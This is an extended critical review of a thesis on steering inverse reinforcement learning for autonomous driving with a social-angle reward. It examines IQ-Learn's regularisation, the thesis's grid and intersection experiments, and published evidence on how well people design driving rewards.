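The social impact reward is therefore only slightly better than the neighbours' reward at separating the prosocial and altruistic experts. The difference between the two experts' social returns is still negligible on Koev's scale. If the returns followed bell curves, a random altruistic episode would have a higher social return than a random prosocial one only about 55 per cent of the time. The neighbours' reward is much better at distinguishing egoistic from prosocial driving.

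Koev acknowledges that the gap between the experts is modest and argues that their order is what matters. Because the more social expert always has the higher average, training pushes the learned reward in a consistent direction, and small pushes accumulate. But the neighbours' average reward also ranks the experts correctly, at 7.00, 12.16 and 12.24. The argument supports the social impact reward only to the extent that 0.17 is a stronger push than 0.02.

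The individual reward separates the prosocial and altruistic experts far better than either social signal does. These experts differ mainly in how much progress they make, and only slightly in how much they help or disturb their neighbours.

The test also requires knowing which drivers are prosocial, and a designer may not know this. Koev could choose the weights "to ensure social signal separability" because the experts came with labels. Recordings of real drivers don't have such labels, so a designer would have to label some drivers first, or tune the weights in a simulator and hope that the weights suit real traffic.

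### What an angle of 45° means

In the psychologists' tests, both payoffs are in the same currency. Murphy and colleagues paid 50 Swiss cents per unit to either person, so 45° means that a franc for someone else is worth as much as a franc for oneself. In Koev's reward, one part is in units of progress, speed and arrival and the other in units of yielding and braking, so equal weights don't mean caring equally about oneself and others.

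The experts' returns show how much depends on the units. The following calculation isn't in Koev's thesis but uses its figures. The score of each expert at a social angle α is

cos α · (individual return) + sin α · (social return).

At 45°, the egoistic expert scores 0.707 × (7.13 − 2.00) = 3.63, the prosocial expert 3.93 and the altruistic expert 1.25, so the prosocial expert wins narrowly. The egoistic and prosocial experts tie when

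tan α = (7.13 − 4.88) / (0.68 + 2.00) = 0.84,

which gives an angle of about 40°. The prosocial and altruistic experts tie at about 77°. Among these three policies, α therefore selects the egoistic one below 40°, the prosocial one between 40° and 77°, and the altruistic one above that.

If the designer halves all the weights in the social impact reward, the experts drive as before, but their social returns become −1.00, 0.34 and 0.88.

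| Social weights | Egoistic expert selected | Prosocial expert selected | Altruistic expert selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koev's | Below 40° | 40° to 77° | Above 77° |
| Halved | Below 59° | 59° to 84° | Above 84° |
| Doubled | Below 23° | 23° to 66° | Above 66° |

If the weights are halved, a target of 45° selects the egoistic driver, and even a 17 per cent reduction would be enough. The designer can't determine from the data whether yielding to one car should earn 0.2 or 0.1, so a target of 45° has no clear meaning until somebody has justified the chosen reward.

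Other definitions of the social signal have the same problem. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* averages the rewards of the other vehicles, while *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) uses their total utility. With four neighbours, the total is four times the average, so an angle of 45° with the total is equivalent to 76° with the average. *Learning-based social coordination* also finds that an angle between the two extremes gives the most socially favourable outcome, but another designer can't reuse that angle without also using the same rewards.

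### Why the recovered angle misses the target

Koev proposes checking a trained policy by computing its recovered angle from its average returns:

recovered angle = atan2(social return, individual return).

The function atan2 gives the direction of a point on a plot with individual return on the horizontal axis and social return on the vertical axis. Koev presents this as a check that a policy has the intended social alignment, and expects the recovered angle to be close to the target if training succeeds. But not all of the experts pass this check, even though Koev trained them directly on the weighted sum.

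| Expert | Target angle | Recovered angle |
|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 0° | −16° |
| Prosocial | 45° | 8° |
| Altruistic | 90° | 90° |

The gap can arise even if the experts were trained perfectly, because maximising a weighted sum doesn't produce returns in the ratio of the weights. At 0°, the egoistic expert gives the social return no weight, so that return depends on whatever disruption its driving happens to cause. The recovered angle would be 0° only if the social return happened to be exactly zero.

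At 45°, the angles match only if the individual and social returns are equal. A policy that earned 1.7 on each would have a recovered angle of 45°, but it would score 2.40, compared with the prosocial expert's 3.93. Progress earns much more than yielding in this environment, so the best policy for equal weights gets most of its return from progress.

The two angles do match when the available outcomes form a circle around zero, because the best point on the circle for weights cos α and sin α then lies in the direction α. *Social Propensities* (2017) notes that the psychologists' ring test has its centre at zero, and the two options in the example above lie roughly on a circle with a radius of $15. Murphy and colleagues' test uses a less symmetrical set of options, and a perfect altruist scores 61° instead of 90°. They corrected for this by moving the boundaries between categories. A designer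 who wants to interpret a driving policy's recovered angle would similarly have to know which combinations of returns are possible.

The recovered angle also depends on where the designer sets zero for each return. Adding 2 to the individual return of every episode doesn't change which policy is best at any α, but it lowers the altruistic expert's recovered angle from 90° to 41°. Murphy and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting 50, the centre of their payoff range, from each average. Driving returns have no natural centre, and the altruistic expert matches its target only because its individual return happens to be close to zero, at 0.01.

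Designers can make the recovered angle itself the goal. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) computes the angle between an agent's own reward and a summary of the others' rewards, and gives the agent an extra reward that depends on how far this angle is from its target. This brings the angle closer to its target, but it can encourage unwanted behaviour. A car with returns of 4.88 and 0.68 could reach 45° by wasting time until its individual return had also fallen to 0.68, without helping its neighbours.

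## Can a hand-specified social signal choose among conflicting demonstrations?

Koev's method learns a single policy from a social angle that the designer picks and recordings of drivers who behave in conflicting ways. It extends the IRL algorithm IQ-Learn with a penalty that pulls the learned reward towards the designer's mix of individual and social reward. In Koev's simulations, changing only the angle produced quite different driving from the same recordings. It is less clear that a partial specification was enough, because Koev had trained the recorded drivers on the same two reward components.

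### IQ-Learn

Maximum-entropy IRL originally needed two nested loops, one to adjust the reward and another to find the best policy for each new reward. Many later methods train a reward and a policy against each other, which is often unstable. In *IQ-Learn*, Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) replaced the separate reward and policy with a single function, the action value Q.

Once Q is known, the maximum-entropy formulas give V, the probability of each action and the reward, which is

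r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γV(s′),

where s′ is the next state. Suppose that Q is 3 for driving forward, that this leads to a state with a V of 2.5, and that γ is 0.9. The reward for driving forward is then 3 − 2.25 = 0.75.

In the version that Koev uses, the algorithm adjusts Q to minimise

average of [V(s) − γV(s′)] − average of r(s,a) + (1/4c) · average of r(s,a)²,

where c is a constant. If all the averages are over the demonstrations, the γV(s′) in the first term cancels against the one inside r. The first two terms then come to the average of V(s) − Q(s,a), which is minus the log-probability of the recorded actions, so minimising them makes those actions as probable as possible.

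Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the r² term then selects a small reward from those that fit, but does not identify the demonstrator's true reward.

IQ-Learn works well for imitating a single demonstrator. Garg and colleagues gave it one demonstration for each of five simulated robots. On the hardest, a humanoid, it scored 5,227 points against the demonstrator's 5,313, while the next best method scored 645. For a hopping robot, the learned rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.99. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the learned rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so a designer can't simply reuse them where the dynamics differ.

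### Pulling the reward towards a target

Koev's target is the weighted sum of the two hand-specified components:

R = cos α · individual + sin α · social.

The method adds one more term to IQ-Learn's objective, the average over the demonstrations of

(r − λR)².

IQ-Learn's own penalty pulls the reward towards zero, and the new one pulls it towards λR. According to Koev, the model learns how to drive from all the recordings through the original objective, and the new penalty then selects the reward closest to λR from those that explain the recordings adequately.

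This description can't be quite right, because in the maximum-entropy model, rewards that fit the data equally well all give the same action probabilities. Choosing among them wouldn't change how the car drives. To turn mixed recordings into a car that never yields, the penalty has to worsen the fit for the drivers who yield. The method therefore overrides part of the data, and Koev doesn't report how much worse the fit becomes.

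A rearrangement shows how strong the penalty is. Substituting the formula for r gives

(r − λR)² = (Q(s,a) − [λR + γV(s′)])².

The right-hand side is the error that soft Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, minimises when its reward is λR. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) used the same step in *LS-IQ* to show that IQ-Learn with a squared penalty on both the demonstrator's and the learner's data amounts to reinforcement learning with two fixed rewards, high for the demonstrator's actions and low for the learner's. Koev's penalty replaces these two rewards with the designer's reward. Even without the imitation terms, a network could in principle learn from the recorded transitions to drive well according to λR.

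An earlier method also pulls IQ-Learn's reward towards a reference other than zero. In *SPRINQL*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024) start with demonstrations that someone has sorted by skill, and build a reference reward that is higher for the actions of more skilled demonstrators. They prove that this pull removes the guarantees that the problem has a unique solution and that the simple formula gives the best policy for a given Q, so they optimise a better-behaved lower bound. Koev credits the quadratic penalty with "classical well-posedness guarantees" but doesn't make a similar change.

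### What λ controls

Koev calls λ the strength of the regularisation and writes that setting it to 0 recovers standard IQ-Learn. Expanding the square shows otherwise:

(r − λR)² = r² − 2λrR + λ²R².

The last term doesn't depend on Q, so it has no effect on training. The first term doesn't contain λ, so it remains when λ is 0. Koev sets c to 0.5, which gives IQ-Learn's own r² penalty a weight of 0.5, and the first term raises this to 1.5. With λ at 0, the formula is therefore IQ-Learn with three times the usual penalty on large rewards.

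The two penalties combine into one:

0.5r² + (r − λR)² = 1.5(r − ⅔λR)² + a constant.

The combined penalty pulls the reward towards two thirds of λR, always with a weight of 1.5. Raising λ moves this target further from zero, which makes the designer's preference count for more because a larger target implies larger differences between actions. But the designer can't choose a weak pull towards a large target or a strong pull towards a small one. Hoang and colleagues allow both by putting a separate weight in front of the square. Koev's own background chapter also gives the general formula with λ in front.

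If λ is large enough, the target can outweigh the data. Suppose two thirds of recorded drivers stop and one third go, the episode ends after this choice, and R is 1 higher for going. Minimising Koev's full objective then gives stopping the higher value if λ is below 0.375, and going the higher value if λ is above it. As λ passes 0.375, a car that always takes the higher-valued action switches from doing what most drivers did to doing what the designer prefers.

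Because λ and R appear only as a product, this threshold depends on the scale of the hand-written reward. If the designer halves every weight in both components, the threshold doubles. Koev describes the threshold as a property of the environment and the data, which omits this dependence.

### Returns as targets

The learned r also doesn't match R, because r is the reward for a single step, while Koev computes R from cumulative discounted returns. Koev reasons that Q-values are cumulative, so r should be on a similar scale. But r is the difference between Q(s,a) and γV(s′), so most of the cumulative part cancels.

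The choice can change which behaviour the target favours. Suppose a car in Koev's larger grid has six cells to cover. With Koev's weights and no discounting, driving at full speed takes three steps and earns 2.3, while driving at half speed takes six steps and earns 1.4. If the target for each step is the return from that step to the end of the journey, the targets add up to 6.6 for the fast car and 9.9 for the slow one, because the slow car's arrival bonus is counted six times instead of three. Koev's egoistic car still drove at full speed, so this effect didn't decide the outcome there. But the effect does mean that the penalty's target differs from the reward on which Koev trained the experts, although both have the same components.

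Random traffic adds a further distortion. Kang shows that squaring an error computed from one sampled next state adds γ² times the variance of V(s′) to the average penalty. If the next state is worth 4 or 0 with equal probability and γ is 0.99, the penalty averages about 3.9 even when the average reward matches the target exactly. Training therefore also favours Q functions whose values change little with what the other cars do. This doesn't affect the smallest grid, where nothing is random.

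### Two alternatives that Koev set aside

Koev considered two other ways to bring in the target but reports no experiments with either. One was to subtract λR from r inside IQ-Learn's objective. Koev objects that subtracting it in the r² term would penalise the designer's fixed target, and that subtracting it only elsewhere would make the objective inconsistent. But in Garg and colleagues' formula, the other term is a plain average of r, so subtracting fixed numbers from it wouldn't affect training. Subtracting λR in the squared term gives (r − λR)², the penalty Koev adopted.

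The other alternative was to sample recordings with a high R more often. Koev argues that this gives the network no direct information about the reward and wastes useful examples. For instance, an egoistic driver's skilful lane change would rarely appear in training.

### The experiments

Koev tested the method in three environments of increasing difficulty. The first is the five-by-five grid with one other car. The second is a seven-by-seven grid in which the agent's car can stop, move one cell or move two cells per step. The other cars have right of way, and the second of them appears at random. An episode lasts at most 25 steps. This grid has 12,096 states, few enough to compute optimal policies exactly.

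The third is a four-way intersection without traffic signals in Highway-Env, a driving simulator. A neural network receives 70 numbers describing up to ten vehicles and, once per second, chooses a target speed of 0, 4.5 or 9 metres per second. The simulator steers the car. Other drivers vary in their preferred speed, following distance and braking.

In each environment, Koev trained an egoistic, a prosocial and an altruistic expert by maximising R at 0°, 45° and 90° respectively. At the intersection, training took five million simulated steps per expert. Koev then recorded the experts and mixed the recordings in equal parts. Every learner trained on the same mixture, and only the target angle changed. Koev aggregated the results over five random seeds.

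### Results in the grids

| Target angle | Behaviour in the 5×5 grid | Behaviour in the 7×7 grid | Recovered angle, 7×7 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain IQ-Learn) | Waits four steps, then crosses | Stops before the junction and never crosses | 152° |
| 0° | Drives straight through | Crosses at full speed whatever the traffic | −42° |
| 45° | Waits one step, then crosses | Stops for a car one cell away, and sometimes crosses when traffic is at least three cells away | 39° |
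| 90° | Waits four steps, then crosses | Stops before the junction and never crosses | 152° |

The penalty clearly changes the car's behaviour at 0° and 45°. The most interesting result is at 45° in the larger grid, where the car yields or pushes ahead depending on how close the traffic is.

At 90°, the car behaves exactly as it does without the penalty in both grids, so these runs can't show whether the penalty had any effect. In the smaller grid, the behaviour isn't especially considerate, because one wait is enough to let the other car through and the remaining three waits help nobody. The recovered angle of 152° in the larger grid is above 90° because the car's individual return is negative. The car loses 0.3 at every step and never arrives.

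Koev attributes the unpenalised car's behaviour to IQ-Learn randomly locking onto one of the conflicting demonstrations, but the recordings suggest a less random explanation. The state in the larger grid includes the car's own speed, and an egoistic expert has little reason to stop before the junction. Recordings of cars that have already stopped there therefore come mostly from the other two experts, and an altruistic expert that keeps waiting adds another at every step. Once the learner has stopped, most of the examples for its situation show a car staying where it is, even though each expert supplies a third of the whole data set.

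Koev also varied λ from 0 to 5 in the larger grid, but only for the egoistic target. With λ up to 0.5, the car kept its unpenalised behaviour. At about 0.7 it began to change, slowly and with large differences between seeds. From 1.0 it changed quickly and reliably, and above 1.5 a larger λ made no difference. The share of episodes with a successful crossing rose from below 40 per cent to nearly 100.

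Koev considers this reassuring because a designer only has to check that λ is large enough. But it also means λ works as a switch in this grid, and no stable setting produces a slightly more assertive car. The car settled at −42°. Koev treats that angle as the target in this sweep, although the designer's target was 0°.

### Results at the intersection

The table gives averages and, for collisions and arrivals, standard deviations across seeds. Episodes with neither a collision nor an arrival ended when time ran out. The last column, calculated from Koev's figures, gives collisions as a share of the episodes that ended in a collision or an arrival.

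| Policy | Collisions | Arrivals | Speed (km/h) | Recovered angle | Collisions among finished journeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IQ-Learn | 18.0 ± 2.6% | 23.6 ± 1.4% | 10.2 | Nearest to prosocial | 43% |
| Learner, target 0° | 29 ± 4.0% | 55 ± 3.3% | 20 | 0° | 35% |
| Egoistic expert | 29 ± 5.4% | 70 ± 5.3% | 28 | −16° | 29% |
| Learner, target 45° | 23 ± 2.5% | 46 ± 1.7% | 16 | 30° | 33% |
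| Prosocial expert | 25 ± 1.5% | 54 ± 2.7% | 16 | 8° | 32% |
| Learner, target 90° | 11 ± 1.7% | 1 ± 1.2% | 3.8 | 131° | 92% |
| Altruistic expert | 29 ± 3.1% | 0 ± 0.0% | 5.8 | 90° | 100% |

The target angle has a large effect here. The egoistic and prosocial learners arrive about twice as often as the car without the penalty, and the differences among the three learners are much larger than the spread between seeds. The altruistic learner also differs from the car without the penalty, which it did not do in the grids.

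Koev reads the results as a trade-off in which collisions fall from 29 to 23 to 11 per cent as the car becomes more social, but arrivals fall too. The last column suggests that collisions fall mostly because the cars cross less often. The egoistic and prosocial learners crash in about the same share of their finished journeys, and the altruistic learner's few finished journeys almost always end in a crash. None of the cars, including the experts, drives safely.

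The recovered angles are weak evidence of success, because the experts miss their own target angles. A perfect copy of the egoistic expert would have been 16° off target, yet Koev calls the egoistic learner's 0° a perfect match. The prosocial learner is also closer to 45° than the prosocial expert, though it arrives less often than the expert.

The prosocial learner crashed in 23 per cent of episodes and the prosocial expert in 25 per cent. Koev emphasises this comparison, calling it "direct empirical evidence" that the method separates driving skill from social intent. In Koev's account, the learner picked up extra caution from the altruistic recordings while remaining prosocial.

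The difference is too small to support this. With standard deviations of 2.5 and 1.5 points over five seeds, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 point in the expert's favour to 5 points in the learner's. The learner also arrived 8 points less often and ran out of time 11 points more often, so any reduction in collisions could come from fewer crossings. Koev describes the seeds for the unpenalised car as evaluation seeds. If they changed only the test traffic, the spread also leaves out differences between training runs.

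The altruistic learner's failure to arrive is different because the altruistic expert never arrives either. At 90°, the designer's formula for R rewards stopping near other cars and gives no weight to arriving, so the learner is behaving as specified. A better IRL algorithm would not fix this fault in the specification.

### Is the partial specification sufficient?

Koev concludes that the method "effectively resolves behavioural ambiguity" and that the partial specification is enough to do this without limiting the driving skill learned from the data. The best evidence for the first conclusion is that one data set produced clearly different policies in all three environments. The designer didn't have to label the recordings by group, decide how many groups there were or pick a reward from a list afterwards. Plain IQ-Learn gave the designer no control over which behaviour it learned.

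But in this supposedly partial specification, the designer gives the learner the entire reward that generated the behaviour it must recover, apart from the use of returns. Koev trained the experts on the same individual and social components that make up R, combined at the same angles, leaving no part of the reward for the demonstrations to supply.

The individual component already rewards progress, speed and arrival, and penalises collisions, which undermines the claim that the skill comes from the data and only the social intent from the designer. At 0° this component is the whole target, and at 45° it has the same weight as the social component. Training on the penalty alone would be reinforcement learning, so the experiments can't show how much of the driving the cars learned by imitation.

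A designer who has R and a simulator can also do without IRL, as Koev did to make the experts. The experts arrived more often than the corresponding learners, by 15 percentage points in the egoistic case and 8 in the prosocial one. The egoistic learner was stationary for 21 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent for its expert. It also ran out of time in 16 per cent of episodes, against 1 per cent, and crashed just as often. Koev suggests that this learner is more moderate because it has seen cooperative driving, but the results look more like interference from the other recordings than added skill. The method could still be useful where no simulator exists, but the designer would then need another way to compute both components for every recorded transition.

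The 90° target is the only case where R contains nothing about the car's own journey. The learner hardly ever crossed, even though the demonstrations included many successful crossings, so the demonstrations failed to compensate for a badly chosen target. This doesn't rule out demonstrations filling a gap in the specification in other cases, because the social reward here actively favours staying put.

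Koev's introduction presents the regulariser as a solution for data in which a minority of reckless drivers contaminates mostly safe recordings, but Koev didn't have time to run the experiment planned to test this. The egoistic expert is assertive but not deliberately disruptive, so its recordings can't substitute for those of reckless drivers. Koev also didn't test a social signal that was wrong or incomplete, a mixture with unequal shares, or recordings of human drivers.

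### Experiments that would decide

The most informative experiment would remove the imitation terms and train on the penalty alone. If the cars drove just as well, the demonstrations would only be providing a record of how traffic moves. A second control would keep the imitation terms and set λ to 0, to separate the effect of the target from that of the stronger r² penalty.

Testing whether a partial specification is enough requires experts whose reward contains something that R leaves out. For example, Koev could train experts that also avoid hard braking and leave braking out of the target. If the learner followed the chosen angle and also braked gently, it must have learned the gentle braking from the recordings. Measuring how probable each expert's actions are under each learned policy would show which parts of the data the penalty overrides.

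The social signal might work equally well if it only chose among rewards that had already been learned. Mone and Cavalcante Siebert, who supervised the thesis, also helped develop CoMI-IRL, which groups demonstrations by behaviour before learning a reward for each group. Koev objects that such methods give the designer no way to decide which reward the car should use. A designer could compute the average R of each group and deploy the policy of the highest-scoring one. The three experts at the intersection average 28, 16 and 5.8 kilometres per hour, so they should be fairly easy to tell apart. The hand-written formula would only have to rank three groups, and its errors would matter less than when it shapes the reward at every step. Mone and colleagues also designed CoMI-IRL to take in new behaviours without full retraining. Koev cites CoMI-IRL but doesn't compare it with the method in the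 thesis.

Further runs could vary the shares of the three experts, add reckless drivers, and try target angles between the three that Koev tested. Those three match the angles used to train the experts, so the results don't show whether a target of 20° or 60° would produce a new kind of driving or one of the existing three. Separating the weight of the penalty from the size of the target would show whether the sudden switch at λ between 0.5 and 1.0 is avoidable.

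Recordings of human drivers are the hardest test because nobody knows the drivers' true rewards. *SocialTraj* (2025) uses maximum-entropy IRL to estimate a driver's social angle from the observed path, and such estimates could sort recordings into groups for testing Koev's method. But the estimates would still depend on a hand-written reward formula, so their agreement with Koev's method wouldn't prove much if both used similar formulas. A more independent check would be to ask people how considerate the resulting driving is, without telling them the target angle.

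## How much work does the decomposition leave to the designer, and what does it buy?

For the simulated intersection, Koev had to choose about seventeen numbers. The table lists them and shows which ones a designer would also need when writing the whole reward by hand.

| Part | Values | Count | Needed in a fully hand-written reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual weights | Progress 2.0, speed 0.5, collision −2.0, arrival 1.0, each step −0.15, running out of time −0.5 | 6 | Yes |
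| Social weights | Yielding 0.2, disruption −1.0, forcing a full stop −1.5, a neighbour's crash −5.0 | 4 | Yes, if the car should be considerate |
| Speed thresholds | 1 m/s and 5 m/s | 2 | Yes, if the car should be considerate |
| Zone distances | 8 m and 20 m | 2 | Yes, if the car should be considerate |
| Social angle α | 0°, 45° or 90° | 1 | Yes, as the relative weight of the two parts |
| λ | Varied between experiments | 1 | No |
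| Discount for the target's returns | 0.99 | 1 | No |

The total is approximate because the −1.5 comes from the larger grid. Koev writes that the intersection uses the same weights, but the intersection formula has no separate term for a full stop.

A designer writing a considerate reward by hand in the same form would need the first fifteen numbers. The method also needs λ and the discount for returns, so in this experiment it takes slightly more specification than writing the entire reward. Two of the seventeen numbers are redundant, because a designer can undo any rescaling of the individual or social weights by adjusting α and λ.

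On a real road, specifying only part of the reward could still save a lot of work. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Koev's components cover collisions and progress but leave out comfort and most traffic rules. Demonstrations could therefore, in principle, teach a car to brake gently or keep its distance without anyone writing a formula, though the experiments don't test this.

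### What a new road layout requires

The influence zone is the part a designer most clearly has to redo, since its two distances and list of lanes describe one particular junction. But Koev changed more than the zone between environments. From the larger grid to the intersection, the collision penalty fell from 5 to 2, the arrival bonus from 2 to 1 and the step penalty from 0.3 to 0.15, while the speed weight rose from 0.4 to 0.5. Koev also added the terms for progress and for running out of time. The social weights stayed the same.

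The individual weights might still work at a different junction, since changing junctions is a smaller change than moving from a grid to a simulator. A designer would still have to check them because, for example, the step cost adds up on a longer route while the arrival bonus stays the same. Faster roads would need new speed thresholds, and a junction where the car has priority would need a different yielding term. The designer would also have to test λ again.

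### How well people write driving rewards

Most of the evidence on this is several years old, and it isn't encouraging. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten in detail, and for nine of those they had to contact the authors for information missing from the papers. They also developed eight sanity checks for flaws in a reward, and a designer can apply most of these checks before training.

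One way to check a driving reward is to compare the returns for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. But the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre and subtracts about 2 points for a crash that also leaves the lane. On a 1-kilometre route, crashing halfway earns 501 points and staying parked earns 0. Knox and colleagues could apply this check to nine rewards, and seven gave the crash a higher return.

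A further check asks how many crashes a reward tolerates. Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward for crossing a junction is one of the two that rank the crash below staying parked. It gives −0.01 for every fifth of a second, −10 for a crash and +1 for getting across. The returns, without discounting, are:

- Success after 4 seconds: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8
- A crash halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1
- Standing still until the 20-second limit: 100 × (−0.01) = −1

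If p is the share of attempts that succeed, driving is exactly as good as standing still when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p ≈ 0.83, or about five successful crossings per crash. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so this reward favours driving even if the car crashes every 110 metres.

Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a crash about every kilometre would be acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. The junction reward's crash penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 just to make crashing more often than those drivers unacceptable.

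One reason to choose low penalties is that a learner that still crashes often may respond to a huge penalty by learning not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually as the learner improves. Demonstrations can provide such a starting policy, so a designer who has them should be able to use more realistic penalties than one who trains from scratch.

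Under Koev's individual reward, a car with a target of 0° also does better by crashing after five seconds than by standing still for the whole 20-second episode. Standing still brings a penalty of 20 × 0.15 + 0.5 = 3.5. The crash brings a net penalty of at most 5 × 0.15 + 2 = 2.75, and less if the car received any reward for speed and progress beforehand. At 45° the order reverses if the crash also counts as a neighbour's crash, because the social component then subtracts another 5.

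The table lists all eight checks. Knox and colleagues treat failing any of the first four as a fault and any of the others as a warning. The last column shows the results of applying the checks to the figures in Koev's thesis.

| Check | Published driving rewards | Koev's intersection reward |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reward a way of driving instead of an outcome? | 13 of 19 did | Yes, it pays for slowing down near neighbours whether or not they get through |
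| Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked | The individual part ranks a crash above standing still |
| How many crashes does it tolerate? | All 9 tolerated more than drunk teenagers have | The individual part sets no limit |
| Does it contain a loophole? | No catastrophic ones found | A car can stop in the influence zone and collect yielding rewards |
| Does it leave out something important? | Not counted | Comfort, pedestrians and cyclists |
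| Does it count something twice? | Not counted | Speed, progress and the step cost all favour arriving sooner |
| Did the designer tune it by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 cases where the authors described the process | Koev chose the social weights so that the experts' returns would differ |
| Is the description complete? | 1 of 10 was | Nearly, but the formula and the text disagree about small speed losses |

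Some of these faults are easy to fix once noticed. Koev could raise the collision penalty, for instance. Finding the right measure for each outcome is harder. Knox and colleagues tried to define progress as the share of the route completed, but realised that a taxi that always stops halfway would score the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though they would much prefer to use the second.

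In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found similar problems in newer work. Most of the rewards they reviewed add up the terms, so only its size gives a collision term priority over progress. Other designers tune the weights by hand, without clear guidelines. Many leave out comfort, and none of the reviewed rewards adapts to the driving context. Abouelazm and colleagues consider ranking the objectives instead of weighting them, so that comfort counts only after the car has met a safety threshold. This removes the weights, but the designer then has to set the thresholds.

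Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation already does this for preventing one statistical death, which it valued at $11.6 million in 2020. Using money would also give a social angle of 45° a clear meaning, since a dollar's worth of delay for a neighbour would count as much as a dollar's worth for the passenger. However, someone would still have to set a dollar value for outcomes such as being cut off at a junction.

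### Studies of people designing rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) ran computational experiments and a controlled study of experienced practitioners. Both showed that people can overfit a reward to the learning algorithm they test it with, so that it works well with that algorithm and its settings but not necessarily with others. A designer who adjusts the social weights until one neural network drives well might therefore have to adjust them again for another.

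Booth and colleagues also found that practitioners tend to judge each action in each state on its own, while the algorithm maximises the total reward over time. Judged this way, Koev's bonus of 0.2 for yielding to one car looks small beside the 1.0 for arriving, but a stationary car can collect the bonus every second and loses only 0.15 per second for the delay. If the two components have equal weights, waiting beside a single neighbour increases the total reward for as long as the neighbour stays, apart from the penalty of 0.5 if time runs out.

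Designers may do better if they work on one situation at a time. For *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) recruited 30 people online for a grid navigation task and 60 for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Participants adjusted sliders for the reward weights until the robot's path matched one they had been shown. In one condition, a single set of weights had to work in every environment. In the other, participants chose separate weights for each environment, and an algorithm combined them.

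The algorithm treats each set of weights as evidence about the true reward. It assumes that a designer is more likely to choose weights w in an environment if they produce a good path there:

probability of choosing w ∝ exp(β · true return of the path that w produces),

where β describes how reliable the designer is. A reward is then plausible if it would rate the chosen path highly in every environment.

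Across the two tasks, working on one environment at a time took 51 per cent less time on average, and participants rated it 85 per cent higher for ease of use. In new environments, the resulting rewards also led to paths that fell short of the best possible return by 70 per cent less. In follow-up experiments on a wider range of grids, the advantage shrank to 26 per cent less time and a 44 per cent smaller shortfall in return. The two methods performed about equally when every environment contained all the relevant features, because each small problem was then as complicated as the whole.

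A designer could use this approach for a crossroads, a roundabout and a slip road, since each raises different problems. The approach would combine the weights, but the designer would still have to define the influence zones separately. The participants also had an easier job than Koev because they could see the correct path. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge that designers in practice have to work out what the robot should do. Working that out may be the hardest part of specifying considerate driving.

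More recent studies test tools that help designers check a reward against someone's preferences. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose between reward functions on behalf of another person, with different kinds of assistance. These included the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a score for how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with that person's ranking. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) made the task more realistic by asking 11 practitioners to set the weights of eight features from scratch, and gave some of them the score as feedback.

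With 11 participants, such studies can reliably detect only large effects. The score extends the check on crashing and parking to many pairs of behaviours, and it could reveal a badly chosen yielding bonus before training. But computing it requires a ranking to compare the reward with, so someone must first decide which of two drives is more considerate.

### A choice that others can inspect

In return for this work, the designer gets a reward whose social part other people can read. Koev argues that if a car's social behaviour comes only from its training data, an auditor has no written statement of the intended behaviour to check it against. With an explicit α, the manufacturer can declare a social profile before deployment, and an auditor can measure the car's behaviour afterwards. Koev sees the same demands for declaration and measurement in the AI risk management framework from NIST,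 the US standards institute, and in ISO/IEC 42001, a certification standard for AI management.

Koev expects this to help with liability too. After an accident involving an opaque system, it is hard to trace the car's behaviour to anyone's decision. If an operator has set α to 0° and this setting is known to cause more collisions, the operator is responsible for that choice, and insurers could charge more for it.

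These benefits depend on more than α. Two manufacturers could declare the same 45° and sell cars that behave very differently, because halving the social weights makes 45° favour the egoistic expert. If λ is too small, the declared angle may have no effect. An auditor would therefore need all seventeen numbers and the formulas that use them. The recovered angle is also a poor test, since even the prosocial expert misses its target by 37°. Measuring behaviour directly, such as how often the car yields and how long it delays others, would be more informative.

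The insurance argument has a similar weakness. Koev bases it on the share of episodes that end in a collision, which is lower for the prosocial learner than the egoistic one. But the two crash about equally often per completed trip, so an insurer who charged by the trip would have little reason to offer the prosocial car a discount.

The strongest practical benefit may be that readers can find mistakes. Anyone with Koev's list of weights can work out in a minute that the individual reward favours a crash over standing still. Knox and colleagues recommend the same checks for learned rewards, but if the reward is a neural network, someone has to run it on suitable examples and can't see which part caused a mistake. They also point out that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true reward.

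### Who should choose the angle?

Koev describes the choice of α as political because it affects people who have no say in it. A passenger may want a fast trip, while a regulator may accept only prosocial driving. A fleet operator has to answer to both and to the public.

An adjustable setting can also make selfish driving easier. Koev gives the example of a delivery company that lowers α to save time while other road users bear the extra risk. A manufacturer could sell the same setting as a "sport" mode. If only one country required considerate driving, cars registered in a neighbouring country could take advantage of cars that always yield. A city could set a minimum level of consideration, but human drivers and exempt vehicles could then exploit the cars that comply.

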